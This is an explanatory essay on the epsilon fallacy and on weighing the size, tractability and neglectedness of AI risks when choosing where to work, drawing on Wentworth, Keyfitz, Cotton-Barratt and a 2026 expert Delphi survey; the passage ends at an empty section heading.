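# The epsilon fallacy in prioritising AI safety work: the size of a problem and the gain from more work on it

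## What the epsilon fallacy is

The epsilon fallacy is the mistake of defending a small improvement because it is positive, without asking what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), named it in a 2018 online essay. Mathematicians use the letter epsilon for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. Wentworth drew his examples from programming and energy policy, but anyone with limited effort to put into a large problem with several parts can make the same mistake.

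People who work on the dangers of AI are in that position. An AI system might escape its developers' control, or a small group might use one to build a biological weapon or seize power. Researchers have proposed several lines of work on each danger, and one person can take up only one or two. Someone who wants to minimise the total danger could work on the largest danger, or could choose the work that would remove the most danger for the next year of effort. These two rules sound similar but often lead to different choices.

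### Size, slope, ceiling and opportunity cost

Suppose that the total risk splits into parts that one can add up:

R = R1(x1) + R2(x2) + R3(x3) + ...

R might be the probability of a catastrophe from AI, in percentage points. Then x1 is the amount of work done on the first problem, and R1(x1) is the risk that remains from that problem after that work. Adding the risks is an approximation, because two disasters can both happen, but the error is slight when each probability is small.

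The *size* of a problem is what it contributes to the total at the present level of work. Its *slope* is how much the total falls for one more small unit of work. This is the negative of the derivative, −R1′(x1), so helpful work has a positive slope. Its *ceiling* is the most that any amount of work could remove, which is the present size minus whatever would remain after unlimited effort. The *opportunity cost* of a use of effort is the value of the best other use of the same effort.

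Here are three invented problems, with work in researcher-years and risk in percentage points.

| Problem | Remaining risk after x researcher-years | Work so far | Size | Slope | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 400/(100 + x) | 100 | 8 | 0.010 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 + 30/(10 + x) | 10 | 2 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 + 5/(40 + x) | 10 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A makes up three quarters of the 10.6-point total, but one more researcher-year on A removes only 0.010 points, while the same year on B removes 0.071. The gain on B is a little less than B's slope because the slope falls during the year. The opportunity cost of a year on A is therefore 0.071 points, and the opportunity cost of a year on B, where the best alternative is A, is 0.010.

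Suppose a researcher spends the year on C. The total risk falls by 0.002 points, which is a real improvement. The researcher commits the epsilon fallacy if they defend the year's work only on the ground that it reduced the risk, because working on B would have reduced it about 36 times as much.

All three curves show diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of work achieves less than the one before. B's slope, for example, drops from 0.075 at 10 researcher-years to 0.033 at 20. A problem's slope therefore changes as people join or leave.

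### The slow program

Wentworth begins with novice programmers who have to speed up a three-step program that takes 100 seconds to run. They start at the top with step 1, which loads a whole library of code although the program needs only one component. They change it to load just that component. Step 1 now runs ten times as fast, but the total run time falls only to 99.7 seconds.

Suppose that step 2 takes 95 of the 100 seconds. Step 2 is then the bottleneck, the part that accounts for most of the result and limits how much improving the other parts can help. Even if the novices made steps 1 and 3 instantaneous, they would save only 5 seconds. Computer scientists call the general form of this limit Amdahl's law. Shortening step 2 by just a tenth would save 9.5 seconds.

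The novices can accept that they started in the wrong place, or they can defend the 0.3-second gain. Wentworth lists the usual defences of such a gain: it is still positive, many small gains will add up to a large one, and the problem is so large that even a small percentage of it matters. He grants that these defences sound reasonable and are even technically true, but says that each ignores opportunity cost.

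A positive gain is better than doing nothing, but the alternative here is working on step 2. Small gains do add up, but in this program everything outside step 2 adds up to at most 5 seconds, and each fraction of a second takes separate work to save. The size of the problem multiplies the gain from the alternative by the same factor. If the program runs a million times a day, the novices have saved 300,000 seconds of computing a day, while cutting a tenth off step 2 would have saved 9.5 million.

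Wentworth also argues that being quick to make doesn't justify a change. Even if the change to step 1 took two minutes, the novices could have spent those two minutes timing each step. Programmers call this profiling, and most of them learn its value by neglecting it. Typically, they improve whatever code looks clumsy, waste some hours with no visible effect, and then run a profiler, which shows that 98 per cent of the run time is in a section they had never thought to look at. Wentworth's rule, which he extends from programming to life in general, is to find the bottleneck before changing anything.

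Programs have bottlenecks largely because they repeat some operations far more than others. If careless code makes a one-microsecond operation take a thousand microseconds, a program that runs it once loses about a millisecond, which no user will notice. Running it on each of 10,000 records takes ten seconds, and running it on every ordered pair of those records takes more than a day. The number of repetitions can differ by many orders of magnitude within one program.

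### Programs and human height

Whether the rule applies to other problems depends on whether they resemble programs, and Wentworth thinks the great majority do. He bases this on the 80/20 rule, the rough generalisation that a fifth of the causes account for four fifths of the effects, which physical scientists know as a power law. His long example outside computing is the fall in carbon emissions from American electricity, which he credits almost entirely to the switch from coal to natural gas. He does not insist on the exact figures, and he told a critic that the important fifth may well contain more than one cause. If the figures are taken literally, the average cause in that fifth contributes sixteen times as much as the average cause outside it. Wentworth thinks a gap of about that size makes work on the other causes a waste of time.

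He allows an exception. A genetic engineer who wants to design a genome for a very tall person has to combine many small changes, because height depends on a great many genes, each with a small effect. Adding up epsilons is not a fallacy here, because there is no bottleneck the engineer could work on instead.

Wentworth recognises such exceptions by looking for a normal distribution, or bell curve. The sum of many small, more or less independent causes tends to follow that curve, whereas if one cause dominates, the sum takes the shape of that cause's own distribution. Adult heights roughly follow the curve, as do short-term movements in the logarithms of share prices. The sign is useful, but it requires many cases. There is only one total risk from AI, so nobody can plot its distribution to find out whether it has many small causes or a few large ones.

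The psychiatrist Scott Alexander leans towards the opposite view in Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He recalls that around the turn of the century the head of the Human Genome Project expected about twelve genes for diabetes. By 2018 the best estimate for a complex trait such as height or intelligence was roughly all of the twenty thousand or so human genes. Alexander suspects that other sciences, psychiatry in particular, make slow progress because their subjects also have very many causes. He compares a study that links depression to zinc deficiency to finding one gene that explains 0.1 per cent of the variation in intelligence. The finding may be sound, but it is hard to know what to do with it. He advises looking for ways to handle very many causes instead of searching for one or ten.

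The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Alexander concedes that multiple sclerosis might explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in depression across a population and still be almost the whole explanation for a few patients. A cause that is an epsilon on average can be a bottleneck in a particular case, and a person choosing where to work on AI risk faces a particular case. Alexander also doesn't claim that everything is like height. For instance, he leaves open whether firms succeed through a few large factors, such as a talented chief executive, or through a million tiny ones. Leaving the question open seems right for any problem whose structure nobody has measured.

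A reader of Wentworth's essay made a similar point against the 80/20 rule itself, arguing that it is a good hypothesis to test but should not be assumed, because it invites cherry-picking. People like to repeat that X is mainly limited by Y, since the claim is short and tells them what to do. Hardly anyone repeats that no single cause explains more than 1 per cent of X. Striking bottlenecks are therefore more likely to be remembered and written about, so the number of known examples is weak evidence of how common they are. The reader advised looking for a bottleneck, because finding one would make large progress easy, and moving on if none turns up. Even then, the small gains may be worth collecting if the whole problem is the bottleneck of a larger one.

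Gus Van Horn's *Picking Productive Pareto Portion Problematic* (2018) reproduces a passage in which the statistician John D. Cook calls it a serious objection that nobody knows beforehand what the most effective 20 per cent will be. Programmers can find out in minutes with a profiler. No comparable tool exists for a catastrophe that has not happened, so the advice to "find the bottleneck first" is much harder to follow there than in programming.

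One participant in the discussion of the essay suggested that both patterns occur because the 80/20 rule may hold best in systems that nobody has yet optimised. People who improve a system fix the largest faults first, which leaves many minor ones. On this account, height depends on many small genetic effects because evolution has been optimising the body for so long, and a program has a bottleneck because its author has not yet looked for one. If that is right, a new field of research should have more bottlenecks than an old one. Another participant added that past optimisation may have served a different goal from one's own. For example, engineers who have spent years making a product faster may have left easy safety improvements undone.

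In a footnote, Wentworth offers a counterargument, crediting the essayist Nassim Taleb. If people are bad at predicting which approach will turn out to be big, it makes sense to invest a little in many, as venture capitalists do, and to expect most to fail and a few to bring in nearly all the return. Each bet looks like an epsilon, but the investor justifies it by its small chance of a large gain, not by a small, certain gain. Since nobody can yet tell which bets will succeed, the investor argues, there is no known better use of the money. Wentworth adds that people who offer this argument tend to end up on the same projects as everyone else, which is not what a portfolio of long shots should look like.

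### The reverse mistake

Wentworth's essay names only one mistake. The reverse mistake is to choose a problem because it is the largest, without asking how much further work would reduce it. In the invented example, a researcher makes this mistake by joining A because it makes up three quarters of the total risk. That researcher is right about A's share, and the researcher who chose C is right that a year there does some good, but neither considered what a year on B would do.

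The advice to find the bottleneck does not prevent the reverse mistake of assuming that the largest step is the best one to work on, and it may even encourage hasty readers to make it. A profiler measures how long step 2 takes, 95 seconds, but not how hard that time is to reduce. If step 2 spends it in a numerical routine that specialists have refined for decades, while step 3 contains an error that adds 3 seconds and takes a minute to fix, the programmer should start with step 3. As one critic of the essay noted, the claim that an approach yields more per unit of effort is "a completely different argument" from the claim that it accounts for most of a result.

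The slope of a problem equals its size multiplied by the fraction of it that one more unit of work removes. If that fraction were the same for every problem, the largest problem would always have the steepest slope. This assumption is a fair first guess for a program that nobody has tuned, which is why profiling works so well for programmers. It is badly wrong in the example, where B is a quarter as large as A, but a researcher-year removes nearly 4 per cent of B and only an eighth of 1 per cent of A. The fraction is thirty times as great for B, so B's slope is seven and a half times as steep.

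Slope is also a limited guide, because it only describes the gain from the next small unit of work. A funder who had to give 1,000 researcher-years to a single problem would remove about 1.67 points by choosing A and about 1.47 by choosing B, which is nearly everything that work on B can achieve. The funder should therefore pick A, while a single researcher with one year to spend should pick B.

Even the funder's reason for favouring A is its higher ceiling, not its size. Of A's 8 points, 6 would remain after any amount of work. If those 6 points were 20, A would be nearly three times as large, but the case for working on it would be the same, since each researcher-year would remove as much as before. Size does set an upper bound on the gain, because nobody can remove more of a problem than there is. C is only 0.6 points, so the funder could know, without estimating any slope, that work on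 it could never achieve as much as work on A or B.

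## Listing the risks and measuring how large each one is

Comparing risks requires a list of them with an estimated probability for each. The probabilities are easiest to use when they add up to the total risk, as small ones nearly do. Some estimates for AI risks are not small, so the gain from removing one risk depends on how large the others are and how they overlap.

### When the entries do not add up

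Suppose that two dangers could each kill everyone, one with a probability of 40 per cent and the other with a probability of 10 per cent. If they are independent, so that neither makes the other more or less likely, people survive only by escaping both, and the chances multiply:

chance of survival = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × ...

With these two dangers, the chance of survival is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the total risk is 46 per cent. Removing the smaller danger completely would reduce the total to 40 per cent, a gain of 6 percentage points rather than 10. In the cases that make up the other 4 points, the larger danger would have killed everyone anyway.

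Removing danger i lowers the total risk by p_i times the chance of surviving all the others, and a partial reduction is multiplied by the same chance. Taking one percentage point off the 40 per cent danger lowers the total by 0.9 points, while taking one point off the 10 per cent danger lowers it by only 0.6. Size therefore matters even to someone who could take the same number of points off either. Progress on one fatal risk also makes work on another more valuable. If somebody cuts the 40 per cent danger to 4 per cent, removing the 10 per cent danger lowers the total by 9.6 points rather than 6. For risks of 2 and 1 per cent, the total is 2.98 per cent, so simple addition is good enough.

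The same two dangers may not be independent. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for three ways they might overlap, assuming that removing one leaves the other as likely as before.

| Overlap between the dangers | Total risk | Gain from removing the 40% danger | Gain from removing the 10% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| They are independent | 46 | 36 | 6 |
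| The smaller strikes only where the larger would strike too | 40 | 30 | 0 |

Removing one danger lowers the chance that any danger on the list happens by exactly the probability that it happens and no other does. This reduction is at most the danger's own probability, and it is zero if the danger only happens when another on the list does too.

### How much a cure for cancer would add

Demographers met this problem in mortality statistics. In the 1970s an instant cure for cancer would have prevented 350,000 American deaths in its first year and lowered the death rate by nearly 18 per cent. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, calculated that eradicating cancer would raise life expectancy at birth by 2.265 years, or 3 per cent, for American men at 1964 death rates.

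The gain from curing cancer is small because the people saved would die of something else fairly soon. Cancer struck Americans only about ten years earlier in life than heart disease did. One can argue that the cure would cut deaths by 18 per cent, or that it would not cut them at all, since everybody dies eventually. Keyfitz named this puzzle after his fellow demographer Conrad Taeuber. He answered that the benefit depends on how long the people saved live before dying of something else. By that standard, ending tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth had achieved a good deal, because many of the people saved were young.

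The years of life gained by removing two causes of death together, such as two kinds of cancer, differ from the sum of the gains from removing each one alone. Keyfitz therefore calculated a measure that can be added across causes, the percentage rise in life expectancy when deaths from one cause fall by 1 per cent at every age. For American men in 1964, the rise was 0.084 per cent for diseases of the heart, circulation and kidneys, 0.030 per cent for cancer and 0.013 per cent for motor accidents. The total for all causes was 0.207 per cent, so a 1 per cent fall in every kind of death would have raised life expectancy by only about a fifth of 1 per cent.

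In 1930 the total had been 0.327, and tuberculosis of the lungs, at 0.0194, contributed slightly more to it than cancer, at 0.0186. Medicine had since removed the causes that killed people long before anything else would have. The remaining causes were concentrated in old age, so each new discovery added less.

Keyfitz also proposed using his figures to choose between research projects of equal cost, by multiplying each cause's figure by the share of its deaths that the project would prevent. A project that prevented 1 per cent of deaths from heart and kidney disease would score 0.084. That is more than the 0.060 for a project that prevented 2 per cent of cancer deaths, but less than the 0.091 for one that prevented 3 per cent. This is a comparison of slopes, so it depends on how much the money would achieve as well as on the figure for each disease.

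A disease can grow in importance as a cause of death even while doctors get better at treating it. In a study of American deaths between 1970 and 2000, Canudas-Romo and others found that people lost more years of life to cancer at the end of the period than at the beginning, although cancer mortality had declined. This can happen because the years lost to one cause of death depend on all the others. The less likely people are to die of heart disease, the longer someone cured of cancer can expect to live.

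The comparison with AI is limited because everybody dies, so a cure can only delay death, whereas humanity might escape an AI catastrophe. But some safety measures would only postpone a disaster, for instance if they keep a dangerous system from one group and another group later builds its own. For those measures, Keyfitz's question of how soon the next cause arrives is the right one to ask.

### Common causes

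Keyfitz assumed that the causes of death were independent, but he thought this assumption was too favourable. People saved from cancer would probably be more prone than others to heart disease and other illnesses, so he treated his figures as upper limits. He also questioned the list itself, because cancer and heart disease might be alternative signs of ageing in the body's cells. If so, curing either might make little difference, and medicine should attack ageing instead.

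The same doubt applies to lists of AI risks. Suppose there is an even chance of a reckless race between AI developers. The race would bring a 20 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system and, independently, a 20 per cent chance of an engineered plague. Neither can happen without the race. Each disaster then has a 10 per cent chance overall, and the total risk is 18 per cent. Preventing one disaster would lower the total by 8 percentage points, but preventing the race would lower it by all 18. A list of only the two disasters leaves out the race, and adding the race as a third entry of 18 per cent brings the sum to 38 per cent, more than twice the true total.

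Preventing the race could do the most good because it is the common cause of both disasters, but it might be far harder than preventing either one, just as slowing ageing has proved harder than treating many of the diseases that come with it.

### Where to divide the list

An entry's rank also depends on how finely the author divides the list. Suppose a list puts loss of control of AI systems at 30 per cent and engineered plagues at 10 per cent, and no two of the disasters can happen together. If a more careful author splits loss of control into six separate routes of 5 per cent each, plagues become the largest entry.

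Dividing the risks differently does not make any project more or less useful. A project that would remove a tenth of the risk from every route to loss of control gains 3 points on the short list and six half-points, also 3, on the long one. A project that would remove a fifth of the risk from plagues gains 2 points on both. Someone who works on the largest entry would pick the better project from the short list and the worse one from the long list. Adding up a project's effects over every entry gives the same answer however the author divides the risks.

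Splitting does help when a project can affect only one of the routes. The most it can achieve is then 5 points, not 30, which the short list would not have shown. It therefore makes sense to divide a list by what a single project could affect, which may differ from how the subject is divided in a textbook.

### Size as a limit on the gain

Once the entries are sensible, their sizes are useful mainly as limits. Amdahl's law gives the limit for computer programs. If one part takes a fraction f of the running time, and a programmer makes that part s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

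1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The first term in the denominator is the time the other parts take, and the second is the time the improved part takes after the improvement. The table gives the results for a part that takes 95 per cent of the time and for one that takes 5 per cent, as in the slow program in Wentworth's essay.

| Speed-up of the part (s) | Whole program, if the part takes 95% | Whole program, if the part takes 5% |
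|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.905 times as fast | 1.026 times as fast |
| 10 | 6.897 times as fast | 1.047 times as fast |
| Unlimited | 20 times as fast | 1.053 times as fast |

No improvement to the small part can make the program even 6 per cent faster. The same limit applies to any sum.

The formula leaves out the effort needed to achieve a given s, which a profiler cannot measure. The fractions also shift as work proceeds. If the large part becomes ten times as fast, a program that took 100 seconds takes 14.5, and the small part's share rises from 5 per cent to 34. Removing the small part would still save only 5 seconds, though its larger share can make it look like a bigger problem than before.

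A problem can be small enough to rule out on size alone, as C was in the earlier example. When its size is uncertain, that test has to use the highest plausible size. A problem that might be anywhere between 0.1 and 10 points therefore stays on the list.

### Measurements and guesses

Programmers can measure the size of a problem directly, but they still need persuading to do it. The computer scientist Knuth (1974) made the case in a passage that the software company MathWorks reproduces. He complained that programmers spend enormous amounts of time worrying about the speed of parts that hardly matter, and that their attempts to make these parts faster leave the program harder to debug and maintain. He warned that "premature optimization is the root of all evil" and advised programmers to forget small gains in speed about 97 per cent of the time.

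Knuth wanted programmers to look carefully at the critical 3 per cent of their code, but only after finding out where it was. He thought guessing in advance was often a mistake, because programmers who had used measuring tools had all found that their intuitions failed. After seven years with such tools, he wanted every compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, to report which parts of the program took the most computing time unless the programmer switched the report off.

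The people he described were guessing about programs they could read line by line and had often written themselves. They were also guessing only about size, which is easier than guessing how much a change would help. Causal profilers, a later kind of tool, are designed to estimate the effect of a change. Anyone who ranks the dangers of AI knows the subject less well and has no running time to measure. Surveying many informed people systematically should cancel some individual errors, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share.

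### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a large exercise of this kind, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which researchers put the same questions to a panel several times. Between rounds, each member sees the others' anonymous ratings and reasons, and can revise an answer without publicly contradicting a senior colleague.

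The 272 panellists came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Each had spent at least two years in a relevant job or had made at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

The panel rated 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The list comes from an earlier project at MIT that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Members rated only the risks on which they claimed some expertise, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

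For each risk over the five years to September 2030, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something the researchers judged comparable, such as the collapse of a continent's infrastructure or of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told panellists to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible.

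The respondents gave answers for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks.

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. It was at least 5 per cent for all 24. The table gives both probabilities for seven of the 24 risks.

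| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
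| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

The last column is calculated from rounded figures, so it is approximate. The first figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9 per cent that remained and the reported fall of 8 points. The 17 per cent for environmental harm and the later 7 per cent for false information appear in a trade-press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Inequality and unemployment stood at 11 per cent with mitigations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* charts all 24 risks in both scenarios.

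### What the panel's figures measure

A "catastrophe" in this study can be an economic loss of $100 billion or the end of humanity. Some panellists evidently had money in mind; one, writing about false information, doubted that any spending could keep the losses below $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues concede that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Someone concerned with human extinction therefore cannot use the table to size the risks, or even to rank them.

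The order of the risks depends on the measure used. The study's main ranking uses average severity, and MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the method, which is to number the severity levels from 1 to 5 and weight each number by its probability. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. On the study's scale, the first would kill at most 99 people, while the second would have an even chance of killing more than a million. False information ranks fifth with a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, while environmental harm has a higher chance, 17 per cent, but is not in the top five.

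The panel gave a low rating to risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale was a harm to an AI system, and several members found the question hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues warn that the low rating does not mean the experts thought the matter unimportant.

The figures are also less precise than they look. The 95 per cent interval is 15.1 to 27.5 for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1 to 24.8 for power centralisation, so it is unclear which risk the panel considers larger. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists in each risk assessed it, who may take a special interest in its dangers. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Panellists disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes,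 which matters most for these comparisons.

The largest risk is 21.5 per cent and the smallest is above 5, a ratio of little more than four. The share of a risk that a year of work removes can easily vary by more than that from one problem to another. If it does, even accurate sizes are almost no help in deciding where the next year of work would do most good.

### Why the 24 figures have no sum

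Adding up eighteen risks of at least 10 per cent and six of at least 5 per cent gives at least 210 per cent, which cannot be a probability. Treating the risks as independent gives a chance of at least 89 per cent that some catastrophe happens by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for that probability, and they note that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If the other 23 catastrophes could happen only alongside the most likely one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5 per cent, and removing any of those 23 risks would not reduce it. The published figures are compatible with any chance from 21.5 per cent upwards.

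Some of the overlap comes from the definitions. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. It is a cause of other entries, as the race is in the invented example.

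The rankings also depend on how the list divides the subject. In a separate question, every panellist chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the panel. Disinformation and influence was chosen by 22.1 per cent, and the loss of a shared sense of reality by 21.6 per cent. If the researchers had treated the last two as a single risk, it would probably have come first, since it would have fallen short only if at least three quarters of the people who chose one had also chosen the other.

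### The gap between the two scenarios

The falls in the table do not measure the gain from more work on each risk. Competitive dynamics ranks only sixth of the seven risks under business as usual and loses the largest share of its risk, but this does not show that the next researcher should work on races between developers.

The fall is the expected result of a package of measures by governments and organisations. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the package short because they feared that a specific budget would bias the answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. Nobody estimated the package's cost. Work on a technical standard that would produce a 5-point fall may be a better use of effort than work on a treaty among great powers that would produce a 10-point fall.

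The average effect of a package of measures can also be far from the effect of the next unit of work. Suppose that 1,000 units of work would reduce a risk from 21 per cent to 12, an average of 0.009 percentage points each. The next unit might remove ten times as much if the easiest reductions come first, or nothing if the measures work only after every government has adopted them. Since the package applies to all the risks at once, part of the fall in one risk may also come from work on another. For example, rules that slowed a race between developers would presumably also reduce the threat from dangerous capabilities.

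Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the larger risks fell by more points. The experts may have thought them easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or they may have had more points to lose. The study's design cannot distinguish between these reasons. Five of the seven risks in the table fell by between 39 and 47 per cent, which is roughly what one would see if many panellists had reduced every risk by a similar percentage without judging each case. The figures for environmental harm and competitive dynamics may reflect opinions more specific to those risks, but they are still opinions about the effect of the whole package.

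The 12 per cent left for dangerous capabilities is the risk the panel expects to remain after practical and affordable efforts, and a larger or cleverer effort might reduce it further. The gap between the risk with and without those efforts therefore doesn't show how much each additional bit of work would reduce the risk, or the largest reduction possible.

The size of a risk does help society decide how much to do about AI in total. Saeri and colleagues observe that many frameworks for managing risk, including those for dams, would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, which is a reason to do more. But size is not enough for one person to decide where to start, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked the risks by perceived danger without studying how far anyone could reduce them.

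The wording on their project's website is less careful. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents expert comments as views on the "tractability" of the most severe harms. In these comments, the experts explain why some harms would persist, for example because the companies that build AI are well placed to capture its benefits, but they don't estimate what any particular measure would achieve. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how well particular mitigations work, which would come closer to measuring what a person choosing between projects needs to know.

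## Estimating how much more work would reduce each risk

Few people have any intuition about how many percentage points one more researcher would take off the chance of an AI catastrophe. This reduction is easier to estimate in parts, because it is the product of three quantities that people can think about separately.

### Three factors

Let R be the size of a risk and x the amount of work on it. The slope is −dR/dx. Multiplying and dividing by both R and x gives

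slope = R × [(−dR/R) ÷ (dx/x)] × (1/x)

The expression in square brackets is the percentage by which the risk falls when the work rises by 1 per cent. This is the risk's *tractability*, and economists would call it an elasticity. The last factor, 1/x, is its *neglectedness*, which is high when few people work on the risk. In words:

slope = size × tractability ÷ current work

Suppose that 1,000 people work on a 20 per cent risk with a tractability of 0.05. Adding 10 per cent more people, or 100, would cut the risk by 0.5 per cent of its current level. That is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001 points per added person. Suppose also that 50 people work on a 2 per cent risk with a tractability of 0.2. Adding 10 per cent more people, or five, would cut that risk by 2 per cent of its current level, which is 0.04 points, or 0.008 points per added person. Each person added to work on the smaller risk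 would therefore reduce it by eight times as many points, because it is a tenth of the size but four times as tractable and has a twentieth of the workers (1/10 × 4 × 20 = 8).

Cotton-Barratt notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours have used an informal version of this scheme to choose causes. They usually call the first factor importance or scale. The product holds for any curve of returns, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes it as free of assumptions. But the estimates of the factors have to be consistent with each other. If someone decides that only 500 of the 1,000 people really work on the 20 per cent risk, a 1 per cent rise in work means five more people instead of ten. Five people achieve half as much, so tractability drops to 0.025 and the slope is still 0.001. Correcting the headcount without also correcting the tractability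 would wrongly double the slope.

People also use "tractability" for what another million dollars would achieve. That figure already reflects how much work others have done, so multiplying it by neglectedness would count neglectedness twice. The three factors also can't be used for a problem that nobody works on, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The slope then has to be estimated directly.

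### Problems of unknown difficulty

One can try to measure a problem's size and the amount of current work on it. Tractability is harder to estimate because it depends on how hard the problem is, which is often unknown even to the nearest factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out what to expect in such cases in a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate roughly what it would take.

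He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D. Work that totals less than D achieves nothing, and work that totals D solves the problem completely. He is interested in people so uncertain that they would put no more than about 30 per cent on D lying in any one tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years. Their beliefs must spread over several orders of magnitude. As an approximation, he gives every tenfold range between a lowest plausible difficulty a and a highest plausible difficulty b the same probability. Then

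chance of success by the time total work reaches z = ln(z/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

If the difficulty could be anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely, each tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Returns are logarithmic, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The gain from one more researcher-year is 1/(z × ln(b/a)), where z is the work already done and a and b are the lowest and highest possible difficulties. The gain is inversely proportional to z, so it falls from 0.11 percentage points after 100 researcher-years to 0.011 after 1,000.

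Someone who used a single best guess of the difficulty would miss this. If they assumed exactly 5,000 researcher-years, they would give the next year of work no chance of success until the total reached 4,999.

The figures above describe expectations before anyone starts work. If 1,000 researcher-years have passed without a solution, the difficulty must be greater than that, and each remaining possibility becomes more likely. The chance of a solution per extra researcher-year is then 1/(z × ln(b/z)), or about 0.022 percentage points, twice the earlier figure. Part of that rise is an artefact, because the model rules out any difficulty above 100,000 researcher-years. Some problems are impossible, and a long run of failure should make people suspect that this is one of them. Cotton-Barratt also tries a Pareto distribution, which gives a chance of α/z, where α is a constant. He expects the conclusion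 to hold if the details change, because both formulas contain 1/z.

The model is meant for problems we know little about, so specific knowledge of a problem should override it. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, so according to the logarithmic rule the first few million dollars would have been extremely valuable. Raising a budget from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for delivering doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a real difference.

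When a research field contains many problems, its actual returns can be logarithmic, as well as its expected returns. Cotton-Barratt supposes that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers start with the easiest problems, they will find about as many that take between 10 and 100 units of work as between 100 and 1,000, so the second group brings about the same benefit for ten times the work. He gets a similar curve if researchers always choose the problem with the highest ratio of benefit to work required. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, marginal returns fall more slowly. In one of his simulations of this case, doubling the work from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the marginal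 return by a factor of about 1.4, while the logarithmic rule predicts a factor of 2.

Some evidence supports the rule. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern. One can use a record like this to estimate the gain from a given percentage increase in work. In Cotton-Barratt's example, investment in medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so a 3 per cent increase in the total research effort adds about 0.6 months of healthy life.

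AI safety has no such record, since nobody can observe the risk falling. The logarithmic rule also may not hold in a field this young. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones, although it measured progress by counting leading contributors, which may be a poor proxy. The difference matters to anyone thinking of joining a crowded area. After the amount of work quadruples, an extra unit of work achieves a quarter as much as before if returns are logarithmic, but half as much if they follow a square root.

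### How much tractability can vary

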